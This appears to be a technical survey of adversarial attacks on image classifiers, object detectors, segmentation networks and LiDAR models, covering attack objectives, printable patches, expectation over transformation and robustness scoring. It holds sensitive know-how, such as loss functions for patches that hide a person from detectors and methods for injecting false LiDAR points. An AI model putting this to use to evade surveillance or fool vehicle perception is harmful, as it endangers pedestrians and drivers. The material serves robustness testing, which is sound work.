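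In a search of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000. If the first square covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image, the side length shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier comparable method. The attack also works on models whose gradients are misleading, a condition called gradient masking. Partly for this reason, the standard classifier test AutoAttack combines a black-box attack of this kind with three gradient attacks.

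Square Attack takes some work to adapt to other tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote it for square images, but a flattened LiDAR scan may be 64 values high and 1,024 wide. Gkillas and colleagues set the initial share of altered values to 40%. A square covering that share of the scan would be 162 values on each side, more than twice the scan's height, so the code has to cap or stretch it. The attack does not work on a raw point cloud, which has no grid on which to draw a square.

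The objective must also change because a segmentation network has a separate margin at every pixel. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) describes designing a black-box attack for segmentation as a separate research question and leaves it to future work. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) makes some progress with an attack that uses only the model's final decisions. It applies the attack to classification, detection and segmentation, with as few as 50 queries per image for the last two.

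### Objectives for classifiers, detectors and segmentation networks

For a classifier, the attack's objective is usually to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

An attacker has more choices with a detector. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a single update rule, essentially PGD, for three goals. Between goals, it changed only the list of detections it compared the output with and whether it lowered or raised the loss. The results below are for a YOLOv3 detector on the PASCAL VOC photographs, scored by mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy measure for detectors. Without an attack, the mAP was 83.43%.

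| Goal | Compare the output with | Loss | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make objects vanish | An empty list | Lower | 0.31% |
| Create false objects | The detector's own clean output | Raise | 1.41% |
| Change the labels | The clean boxes with the least likely labels | Lower | 1.73% |

An empty list works because of the way YOLOv3 computes its loss. The box and class terms apply only to candidates that should contain an object, and the empty list contains no objects. What remains is a constant times

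$$\sum_i -\log(1-\hat{C}_i)$$

where Ĉ is the probability that candidate i contains an object. Lowering this sum pushes down all the probabilities at once, so a second candidate can't easily take the place of the first. A follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), uses the objectness loss alone both to remove objects and to create them.

The same formula won't work for every detector. SSD, which Chow and colleagues also attacked, has no separate objectness score and treats "background" as a class. The shared objective should therefore be defined in terms of evidence that an object exists, and each adapter should specify where to find that evidence. The run record should include the attack's goal, because all three attacks reduce mAP to almost nothing, even though missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there have very different consequences on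 the road.

Chow and colleagues also made a single perturbation that can be applied to any image, and it reduced the same detector's mAP to 14.16%. For another version of YOLOv3, such a perturbation took eight hours to compute and about a millisecond to apply, compared with 0.37 seconds to make a new vanishing attack for each image. A framework should list this attack as white-box because they computed the perturbation for the detector they were attacking, although they call it black-box because applying it needs no access to the detector.

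For segmentation, the simplest objective is the sum of the cross-entropy losses at all the pixels. As Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) explain in *CosPGD*, the loss at a pixel can keep growing after the pixel is misclassified, so PGD may waste effort on a few pixels that are already wrong while leaving others correct.

A network with two classes might give the correct class a probability of 0.9 at one pixel and 0.1 at another. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is that probability, so it is 0.1 at the first pixel and 0.9 at the second. The pixel that the network already misclassifies therefore has nine times as much influence on the attack.

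An earlier method, SegPGD, gives correct and incorrect pixels different weights. CosPGD instead uses a continuous weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. In the example, the weights are 0.99 and 0.11. If the attack treats them as constants during the step, both pixels have the same influence, about 0.1. Because CosPGD doesn't need to class each pixel as right or wrong, it also works for tasks such as optical flow, in which the network estimates how far each pixel has moved between two video frames.

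Even within segmentation, one objective may not be enough. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* combines three attacks with different losses, because some work better at small perturbation budgets and others at large ones. One attack is designed to lower mean IoU, and the other two to lower the share of correct pixels.

### Hiding a person from three kinds of model

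Some newer models find objects from a written request. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared eleven small models of three kinds by training a patch for each to hide the person wearing it. The study changed only the main loss. It used the same patch size, number of training rounds and learning rate throughout, and the same two extra terms to keep the patch smooth and printable.

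A closed-set detector recognises a fixed list of classes. The attack lowers its highest confidence that any candidate is a person:

$$\max_k z_k$$

Here z is the confidence for candidate k. As soon as one candidate falls below another, the attack turns to the new leader.

An open-vocabulary detector can look for any object the user names. It converts the word "person" into a list of numbers t, converts each region of the image into a similar list r, and measures how well they match. The attack reduces the best match:

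$$\max_k \mathrm{sim}(r_k, t)$$

A vision-language model writes its answer piece by piece, as a chatbot does, and the pieces are called tokens. The attack lowers

$$\log p_\theta(b \mid q)$$

where b is the token that opens the person's box and q is the written request, so the model becomes less likely to produce b.

This third loss works better against some vision-language models than others. PaliGemma 2-3B and InternVL3-2B begin a box with a special token, so suppressing that token removes the box. They failed on 55.2% and 57.7% of the images in which they still found the person behind a plain grey patch. The other three models write the coordinates as ordinary text, and they failed in only 9.2% to 20.1% of cases. No single token controls whether their boxes appear, so the attack usually had to move the box instead of deleting it.

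Liang and colleagues conclude that the difference between the most and least affected models reflects what the attack can suppress. The low rates for the three text-writing models are therefore weak evidence that these models are safer. An attacker who studied one of them would probably set out to move the box, an objective the study didn't test. When a stricter position test required an IoU of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the failure rate of one of the three, Qwen3-VL-2B, rose from 20.1% to 95.6%.

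The wording of the request also affects how often an attack succeeds. A patch trained on one request made MiniCPM-V 4.6 fail 9.2% of the time with that request and 42.7% of the time with a paraphrase. The adapter for a vision-language model should therefore treat the request as part of the input, and the tester should try several wordings.

### What an attack may change in a LiDAR scan

Attacks on LiDAR and camera models have similar objectives but allow quite different changes to the input. For LiDAR, Gkillas and colleagues move, remove or inject raw points, or edit the flattened scan.

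#### Moving points

Each point may move at most ε in any direction. If a step moves a point farther than this, projection shortens the displacement without changing its direction. With a limit of 5 centimetres, for example, a 10-centimetre displacement of 6 forward and 8 to the left becomes 3 forward and 4 to the left. Clipping each coordinate separately would give 5 and 5, a displacement of about 7.1 centimetres, which exceeds the limit.

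On the KITTI driving data, PointPillars kept 10.59% of its normal mAP under a limit of 10 centimetres. SECOND, which divides space into small boxes instead of columns, kept 65.48%.

#### Removing points

The attack computes the gradient of the detection loss with respect to each point's position and removes the points with the largest gradients. It does this in ten rounds, leaving removed points out of later calculations. The gradient is only a rough guide, because it describes the effect of moving a point slightly, and deleting a point is a much larger change. Still, removing 1.5% of the points left PointPillars with 57.40% of its mAP and SECOND with 67.98%.

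PGD has no direct way to delete part of an input. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem for inputs such as malware files, where adding a little noise could stop the program from working. The user supplies a list of permitted transformations, and the toolkit searches for a sequence of them that fools the model. The case studies were binary classification tasks, so they don't show that the method works on LiDAR detectors. But the design would let a tester add an operation such as "delete this point" or "turn this car" without rewriting the search.

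#### Injecting points

The attack adds 300 points near the places that most affect the loss, then adjusts their positions without changing the real points. SECOND kept 65.28% of its mAP when the added points could move up to 0.5 metres and 71.12% when they could move up to 0.7 metres, so the larger limit produced the weaker attack. A perfect search would avoid this, because every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the points moved out of the most influential areas. A tester who sees this should fix the search before drawing conclusions about the detector.

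#### Editing the flattened scan

Changing the distance in one cell of the scan moves the point along its laser beam, which is closer to what a sensor could record than moving the point sideways. However, many segmentation networks also store the point's x, y and z coordinates in the same cell. If the attack changes all these numbers independently, they no longer describe a single position, so no real scan could contain them. The units also matter, because an ε of 0.3 means 30 centimetres only if the network takes distances in metres without normalising them.

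### Attacks that do not carry over

Some attacks exploit a step that not every model has. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) describes RAP and CAP as attacks built for two-stage detectors. A YOLO detector predicts its boxes in one stage, so it has no proposals to attack.

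Other attacks target non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. Winter and colleagues describe two of them. Daedalus shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so the detector keeps them all and reports many densely packed false objects. PhantomSponges adds so many false candidates that the step slows down, which could delay a vehicle's reaction. But DETR, a transformer-based detector, learns to output one box per object and normally doesn't use this step.

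An attack can also require too much computation for some models. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that JSMA, an older attack, needs the gradient of every output, not just of the loss. That is manageable for a classifier with ten classes, but a network that gives 20 class scores for each cell of a 64 by 1,024 scan has 1,310,720 outputs. An interface that returns only the gradient of the loss can't provide the output gradients that JSMA needs.

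The framework should detect these cases before it runs anything. ART checks whether a model has a gradient method, which helps, but two detectors can have the same methods and different internal steps. The model's metadata should therefore also state whether it uses region proposals, non-maximum suppression or an objectness score. If an attack doesn't apply, the framework should record that and why, and leave the attack out of the averages. If four attacks each succeed half the time and a fifth doesn't apply, counting the fifth as a failure would reduce the average success rate from 50% to 40% and make the model look safer.

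Leaving the attack out means an unusual model faces fewer attacks than a common one, so the framework should, where possible, substitute another attack with the same goal. For DETR, it could replace Daedalus with an attack that directly raises the scores of false objects. This tests whether an attacker can create false objects, but not whether they can slow the detector down. If no suitable substitute exists, the results should show that the attack is missing.

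### When the target gives no gradients

A tester who doesn't have the target's gradients can use a search such as Square Attack, or can make the attack on a surrogate (a different model whose gradients are available) and then try it on the target. Assion and colleagues treat the choice of model as another part of the attack that the tester can swap. With an interface like LiDAR-SHIELD's, the engine would send its gradient requests to the surrogate and its final prediction request to the target. A reusable framework helps because every model that testers have already connected can serve as a surrogate for the next one.

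An attack made on one surrogate may depend on that model's peculiarities. To avoid this, the tester can attack several at once:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_m w_m L_m(x+\delta, y)$$

L is the loss of surrogate m, and w is its weight. The PGD loop stays the same, except that it adds up several gradients before each step.

The weights need care because the losses of different detectors can have very different scales. If the gradient at one pixel is +5 for one surrogate and −1 for each of two others, the sum is +3, so the attack brightens the pixel even though two of the three gradients favor darkening it. Scaling each model's gradient to the same length before adding them prevents one model from dominating just because its loss uses larger numbers. If the surrogates need different image sizes, the engine must also pass each gradient back through the resizing step before adding them.

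Winter and colleagues review ensemble attacks that include CAA and EBAD. CAA also exploits context, such as which objects usually appear together, while EBAD queries the target to adjust how much each surrogate contributes. Such methods are less mature for detection and segmentation than for classification, where researchers have studied transfer much more. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* describes ensembles and several other transfer techniques as largely unexplored for detection and segmentation.

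If the surrogate attack fails, the tester learns little about the target, since the surrogates may have been too different from it. Success is more informative because it shows that an attacker could fool the target without querying it. A tester who can query the target can combine the two approaches. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention a method that estimates the target's gradient only along directions derived from the surrogates, which leaves far fewer directions to try. They warn that comparisons of such methods often count the queries but omit the resources needed to train the surrogates, which can be substantial for large image models.

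## How are attacks made to work when printed and seen through a camera?

Most of the attacks above change the model's input data directly. A person who wants to hide from a surveillance camera usually can't do that, but they can print a patch and wear it. The printer then alters the colours, the camera views the patch from an angle the attacker didn't choose, and the light changes through the day. An attack fitted to one image often fails after even a small change of this kind.

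### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put these changes inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views. For a patch p, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write it as

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T}\big[L(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\, y')\big]$$

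Here x is a background image from a collection X, and t is a transformation that pastes the patch into x at a random position, size and angle, perhaps with different lighting. T is the range of transformations the attacker expects, f is the model, and y′ is the output the attacker wants. E is the average over these backgrounds and transformations.

The attack can't compute the average over all possible views, so it draws a batch of views at each step and averages their gradients. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views for their 3D objects and reused up to 80% of each batch to save rendering time.

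A reusable framework can add EOT without touching the model adapters. Once t has fixed the view and lighting, each pixel of the altered image is a weighted sum of patch pixels plus a constant, so t(x, p) = Mp + b for some matrix M. The gradient for the patch is then

$$\nabla_p L = M^{\top}\,\nabla_{\text{image}} L$$

and the adapter already returns the gradient on the right. The cost is in the number of requests. Braunegg and colleagues ran 500 steps per patch, which with 40 views per step would take 20,000 gradients.

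Attacks on detectors must work across a wider range of views than attacks on classifiers. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) found that their first patterns against the detector YOLOv2 failed when the stop sign moved to another part of the picture. YOLOv2 predicts boxes separately for each cell of its grid, so a pattern fitted to one cell may have no effect in the next. The team solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random during optimisation.

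To design attacks for printed objects, Athalye and colleagues varied the brightness from half to double, varied the strength of each colour channel by up to 30% in either direction, and added camera noise. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle, the target class, in 82 photographs and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10.

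Athalye and colleagues warn that EOT guarantees nothing outside the chosen range of conditions. A pattern that must survive a wider range generally needs a larger change, and if the range is too wide, no pattern will work. A patch that always works from the front but never from the side may have the same average success rate as one that works half the time from every angle, so testers should report success by angle and distance.

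It isn't always clear whether simulating a wider range of conditions has helped. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added simulated rain, fog, snow and other weather when optimising patches against a detector that finds cars from above. They conclude that this didn't help, because the patch on the car's roof cut the detector's objectness score by 53.76%, compared with 72.59% without the weather. But the detector's mAP was lower with the weather-trained patch (4.10% against 5.98%), which suggests that the weather made the attack stronger.

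### Printable colours and smooth patterns

An optimiser that is free to choose any colour will choose some that the printer can't reproduce. It also tends to produce fine, noisy textures, which blur together when the camera is far away. Most patch attacks discourage both by adding two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

The first extra term is the non-printability score. Liang and colleagues use a typical version, where C is a set of printable colours and n is the number of pixels in the patch:

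$$L_{\text{nps}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\ \min_{c \in C}\ \lVert p_{i,j} - c \rVert^2$$

Each pixel's penalty is its squared distance from the nearest printable colour. If a pixel is pure red (1, 0, 0) and the nearest printable colour is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the penalty is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06.

The second term is total variation, the average difference between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(|p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j}| + |p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1}|\big)$$

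N is the number of differences in the sum. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels scores 1, the maximum. A smooth fade from black to white across a patch 160 pixels wide scores about 0.003. Eykholt and colleagues found that total variation gave smoother patterns than the size penalty they had used before, and that these worked from farther away.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, work out how much detail can reach the camera. For a patch R pixels across and s metres wide, seen by a camera whose pixels each cover g metres of ground, the number of patch pixels that fall within the width of one camera pixel is

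$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

The decal was 2 metres wide and 256 pixels across. Each camera pixel covered a width of 5.6 centimetres, or 7.17 decal pixels (ρ = 7.17). The decal therefore appears in the image as a square about 36 pixels wide, and the camera averages out any detail smaller than one of its pixels.

They also question the usual printability score, which compares the patch with a generic list of colours instead of the colours the actual printer produces. When they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the median colour error was 14.4 on a scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested.

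Restricting the attack to printable colours did not always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues optimised decals with the measured colours and with an evenly spaced set of digital colours, using three random seeds for each and keeping every other recorded setting the same. In simulation, the printable decals were clearly stronger against three of six ordinary segmentation networks and weaker against two of four detectors. Further tests ruled out the number of colours and their vividness as the explanation. The available hues did affect the results, so testing with a generic colour list can overestimate or underestimate an attack's strength.

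### From affine transformations to homographies

The random views in EOT are useful only if they resemble what a camera sees. According to SwRI, patches were usually trained before its project with affine transformations, which can move, rotate, stretch and skew a picture. These transformations keep parallel lines parallel and scale all lengths in one direction equally, so the left and right edges of a square patch always come out the same height.

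A camera doesn't behave like that, because nearer things look bigger. Suppose a flat patch is turned by an angle θ about a vertical axis, with its centre a distance d from the camera. A point u metres across and v metres up from the centre appears in the image at

$$x = \frac{f\,u\cos\theta}{d + u\sin\theta}, \qquad y = \frac{f\,v}{d + u\sin\theta}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels. The division is what an affine transformation lacks. A transformation of this kind, which can show a flat surface from any position, is a homography.

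An affine transformation cannot reproduce the perspective distortion of a patch seen at an angle. If a patch one metre square is centred three metres from the camera and turned 40 degrees, its near edge is at a depth of 3 − 0.5 × sin 40°, or 2.68 metres, and its far edge is at 3.32 metres. The near edge therefore looks 3.32 / 2.68 = 1.24 times as tall as the far edge. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the edges are 373 and 301 pixels tall, and the patch's centre line appears 143 pixels from the near edge and 115 from the far one.

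SwRI trained its patches with full homographies and called them "perception-invariant", meaning that they tolerate some rotation in all three dimensions. Each image pixel is still a weighted mix of patch pixels, so the rest of the EOT calculation stays the same. A tester should draw random angles and distances and compute the homography from them, since choosing its eight parameters at random may produce a view that no camera could have.

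Athalye and colleagues had already optimised through a 3D renderer that modelled perspective. Homographies model perspective for flat patches without a renderer, but they can't reproduce a crease in a shirt. They also matter less at a distance. At ten metres, the near edge of the same patch is only 1.07 times as tall as its far edge.

### SwRI's attempts to move a box

SwRI's researchers also tried to make a detector report an object in the wrong place. *Physically realizable adversarial examples for convolutional object detection algorithms* (Chambers and Garza, 2019) describes the work and covers attacks on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and their own single-shot detector.

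Patches designed to shift an object's bounding box by more than 20% of its width or height did not move it that far. Pushing the box's horizontal or vertical position beyond 20% made the detection disappear, so the attack hid the object instead of displacing it.

A shift of 20% would probably not have counted as a success anyway. If a box slides sideways by a fraction s of its width, its IoU with the original is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A 20% shift therefore leaves an IoU of 0.67. Most tests accept a detection at 0.5 or above, so the box would have to move by more than a third of its width to be rejected. A tester who wants to catch smaller position errors needs to measure the shift itself.

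SwRI found that making the detector choose the wrong class, such as bicycle instead of truck, changed the box's position and size more than attacking the position directly. SwRI attributes this to each class being biased towards certain box shapes. This is easy to see in Faster R-CNN, which normally computes a separate box correction for each class. The result is a reason for a framework to measure changes in position during every attack on the class.

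But the evidence is thin. The 20% threshold is the only figure on SwRI's project page. Neither that page nor the paper's abstract gives a success rate, a number of trials, a patch size or a comparison between affine and homography training. SwRI says its patches were smaller than the previous best, but doesn't say by how much. Outsiders can treat the disappearing boxes as a useful observation about three detectors, but they can't tell how often the boxes disappeared.

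### Photographs of printed patches

The APRICOT dataset lets testers study real printed patches without printing their own. Braunegg and colleagues made 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors detect a nonexistent object of a chosen class, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places with their phones.

To measure how much printing weakened the patches, Braunegg and colleagues also pasted them into ordinary images. The table gives the share of images in which a patch fooled the detector it was made for. A "small" patch takes up less than 10% of the image.

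| Detector | False object | Digital, all | Photographed, all | Digital, small | Photographed, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Chosen class | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | Any class | 89% | 43% | 80% | 41% |
| SSD | Chosen class | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| SSD | Any class | 70% | 20% | 53% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | Chosen class | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | Any class | 78% | 29% | 61% | 27% |

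Printing appears to destroy most of the effect in the "all" columns, but those columns partly compare large patches with small ones. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones generally filled about 2%. Among small patches, the photographed ones did better than the digital ones against Faster R-CNN when the aim was a chosen class. They still did worse for "any class", though some of the false objects counted there may have little to do with the attack. Detectors often labelled the patches as kites, and Braunegg and colleagues suspect the bright colours were the reason.

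The photographs also bear on SwRI's argument about viewing angle. Braunegg and colleagues trained their patches with rotation and scaling, but not shear or perspective. Their Faster R-CNN patches produced the chosen class in 21% of head-on photographs, 16% of angled ones and none of the nine severely angled ones.

APRICOT suits a reusable framework because any camera detector can run on the same photographs. DARPA (2021), the US defence research agency, released it with Armory, a testbed built on ART. But the photographed patches can't be changed to target a new detector, so they test only whether attacks on three older models transfer to it. Liang and colleagues' tests included photographs of people in adversarial shirts made for older detectors. Each of the eleven newer models they tested found at least 95% of these people, but this is little evidence of how well a shirt made for one of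 the newer models would work.

### Simulators

Testers have much more control in a simulator than with volunteers using phones. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, lets them put a patch on a virtual vehicle and render the scene from any camera position. Shrestha and colleagues used AirSim, a similar tool for drones, to render 12,562 frames from nine heights, twelve viewing angles and eight directions.

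The tester can render the same view with the attack, with an ordinary design of the same size, and with neither. The ordinary design serves as a control, because any object on a roof can confuse a model. Among vehicles that the segmentation network CLIPSeg found without a decal when prompted to find "a car", it failed on 56.2% with an adversarial decal and 32.6% with the ordinary design.

A simulator leaves out whatever its builders didn't model or the tester didn't switch on. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, used frames with no motion blur and only clear weather, and tested on three vehicles. A patch can also exploit how the simulator renders light and surfaces, and it may then not work on a real camera.

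### Optimising the patch in the real scene

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) presents PAPLA, a framework that projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, updates the patch using the photograph and projects it again. Because the real surface, lighting and camera are part of every step, PAPLA avoids modelling the printer and the light.

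They first showed that ordinary patches worked poorly when printed. They used two attacks from ART to make patches for five objects, including a model car and a cup, and printed the patches on an industrial printer. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one, so printing removed more than three quarters of the patches' effect.

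With PAPLA, YOLOv3's confidence fell to 0 for the stop sign and 0.16 for the model car, compared with 1.00 and 0.96 with printed patches. Outdoors, another detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign.

Athalye and colleagues and Eykholt and colleagues both optimised attacks on a computer that worked when printed. Biton and colleagues' conclusion that attackers must optimise in the physical world to be sure of success is therefore too general. They used ART's default settings, and the ones they list don't include a range of lighting or printer colours. Their printed patches may have failed mainly because they weren't prepared for printing.

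They also blame the difference in colours, noting that 99.34% of pixels changed between the digital and printed patches. But this figure counts a pixel as changed however small the difference is, and 78.26% of pixels also changed between two photographs of the same untouched scene.

PAPLA needs a stationary object, a clear line of sight and a surface that shows the projection. It reduced the detector's confidence by 100% for a white cup but by only 44.76% for a blue one. In tests on the model car, the median drop in confidence was 0.65% at half a metre and 76.53% at one and a half metres. Beyond that distance the detector couldn't find the car even without a patch, so the best results came near the limit of the detector's range. The projector also lights up more of the scene than just the patch, so a test with plain light of the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from the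 pattern.

### How much survives in printed tests

Even a change of room can affect how well a printed attack works. Eykholt and colleagues filmed stop signs that had an adversarial poster or two stickers on them, starting from about nine metres away. They optimised the patterns on YOLOv2 and then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

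| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The poster worked just as well indoors on a detector it wasn't made for, but outdoors its success on that detector fell by more than half. The percentages each come from 200 to 250 video frames, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so they are less certain than if the frames were independent.

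Where the attacker puts the patch can matter more than how well it performs in digital tests. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips were stronger digitally, leaving about 14% of the detector's objectness score, compared with 27% for the roof patch. When both were printed and filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof patch left between 20% and 34% of the score, so it lost little or none of its effect. The strips left 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee think the roof patch did better because it stayed visible more consistently. From 60 metres, the roof patch left 21% of the score in a shaded test but 51% and 75% in two sunny ones.

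Distance usually weakens a printed patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 printed patches under five light levels, and the detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres.

Some recent papers report more encouraging results. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a detector completely missing volunteers who wore printed patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches remained effective after printing.

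Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on model vehicles and recorded no successes, so they calculate that the true success rate is at most 13.3%. If this is the usual 95% limit, it corresponds to 21 trials. In simulation the success rate was 12.1%, and an attack with that rate would still fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time. The test therefore can't show that printing weakened the decal. Testers who expect a success rate this low need many more trials before they can conclude much from a lack of successes.

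### "Physical" attacks that nobody printed

Many evaluations described as physical never use a camera. Shrestha and colleagues note that most published evidence for patches against aerial models is digital. In their comparison of eleven small models, Liang and colleagues used software to paste every patch into the image. They acknowledge this, explaining that "physical" describes the attacker they have in mind, not how they tested. They did use EOT and the two printing terms, but varied the brightness by only 10% either way, whereas Athalye and colleagues allowed for it to halve or double.

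LiDAR tests have the same gap between digital and physical attacks. A real attacker can spoof the sensor by firing laser pulses at it so that it records points where there is no object. Gkillas and colleagues instead edit a recorded scan, and their injection attack can adjust 300 false points individually. A spoofer has to hit the sensor at the right moments and can add points only in the directions the sensor is measuring. The published drops in LiDAR accuracy therefore correspond to the digital results for patches. A framework could make them more realistic by averaging over random errors in the number and position of the false points.

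The run record should state how each attack reached the model (pasted into the image, rendered, projected or printed) so that testers can compare results. For printed patches, it should also list the printer, paper, camera, distance and lighting.

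## How are different models scored on one scale?

After the model processes an altered input, the framework has to determine whether the attack worked. This is easy for a classifier, because its label is either right or wrong. A detector can fail in four ways: it can miss a pedestrian, mislabel one, put the box in the wrong place, or report a pedestrian who isn't there.

Researchers have often defined success separately for each attack, and Winter and colleagues give several examples. EBAD succeeds if the detector gives the object the attacker's chosen label in a box with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.3. ASC, an attack that makes objects vanish, treats a detection as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that varies between detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses a much stricter test, in which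 the attack fails if any predicted box overlaps the true one at all. An attack that leaves a pedestrian with a single box at an IoU of 0.3 would succeed under the usual threshold of 0.5 but fail this test.

### Average precision, step by step

IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 120 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. They share 30 × 120 = 3,600 pixels and together cover 4,800 + 4,800 − 3,600 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

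Mean average precision (mAP) builds on this. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, describe the calculation. The scoring code matches each true object to at most one box of the same class with a high enough IoU, and counts all other boxes as false. It then sorts the boxes from all the images by confidence. Going down the list, it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. Here are five boxes from a test set with four pedestrians:

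| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

For each level of recall, the code takes the best precision at that level or any higher one. This gives 1, 1 and 0.75 for the three pedestrians found and 0 for the one missed, so the average precision is 2.75 / 4, or about 0.69. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes. Many benchmarks also average it over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

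Gkillas and colleagues divide mAP under attack by clean mAP to compare detectors that start from different accuracies. This ratio can be higher for a detector that is less accurate under attack. A detector that falls from 60% to 45% keeps three quarters of its accuracy, while one that falls from 90% to 60% keeps two thirds. A framework should therefore report both mAP values as well as the ratio.

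### What mAP hides

Suppose a detector finds all four pedestrians with a confidence of 0.9 and reports nothing else, so its average precision is 1. An attack lowers all four confidences to 0.2. The boxes keep the same order, so the average precision is still 1, but a vehicle that ignores boxes below 0.5 would miss all four pedestrians. If the attack instead adds a hundred false pedestrians with a confidence of 0.6, the average precision is also 1, because the correct boxes still rank first. A single false box with a confidence above 0.9 would reduce it to 0.8.

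Woo and Lee used the drop in objectness score as their main measure partly because, as they note, thresholds, duplicate removal and shifts in box position can all affect mAP. However, not every detector has an objectness score, so a framework for many models needs measures that work on the final boxes.

### Separating the errors

Winter and colleagues add two measures to mAP. The first, AP_loc, is average precision with all the classes merged into one, so a wrong label costs nothing. The second is the classification success ratio (CSR):

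$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{true objects found with the correct class}}{\text{all true objects}}$$

For each true object, the scoring code takes the most confident box that overlaps it enough and checks the label. When Winter and colleagues ran the label-changing attack EBAD on the detector YOLOv3, CSR fell by 51.0% and AP_loc by only 19.5%. Comparing the two drops shows that the attack mainly affects labels.

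Localisation failures lower CSR because its denominator includes objects the detector missed, although the paper describes CSR as independent of such failures. If an attack hides 40 of 100 objects, CSR is at most 60%, the same limit as if the attack had made the detector mislabel them. Dividing instead by the number of objects that have a well-placed box would isolate the labelling errors.

DARPA's testbed Armory scores object detectors with simple rates. According to its *metrics package* page, Armory ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.5 by default. It then computes the share of true objects found with the right label, the share found with the wrong label, and the share not found, which is called the disappearance rate. A hallucination is a box that doesn't overlap any true object enough. The table shows results from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* for an undefended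 detector on 20 simulated street scenes.

| Attack | mAP | Disappeared | Mislabelled | Hallucinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 16% | 3% | 4.10 |
| Robust DPatch | 0.72 | 32% | 3% | 4.80 |
| Adversarial Patch | 0.38 | 40% | 3% | 42.55 |

Robust DPatch barely changes the mAP but doubles the share of objects that disappear, possibly because it pushes many correct boxes below the confidence threshold without changing their order much. The second attack is far stronger by mAP, but it hides only a few more objects and mainly fills the scene with false ones.

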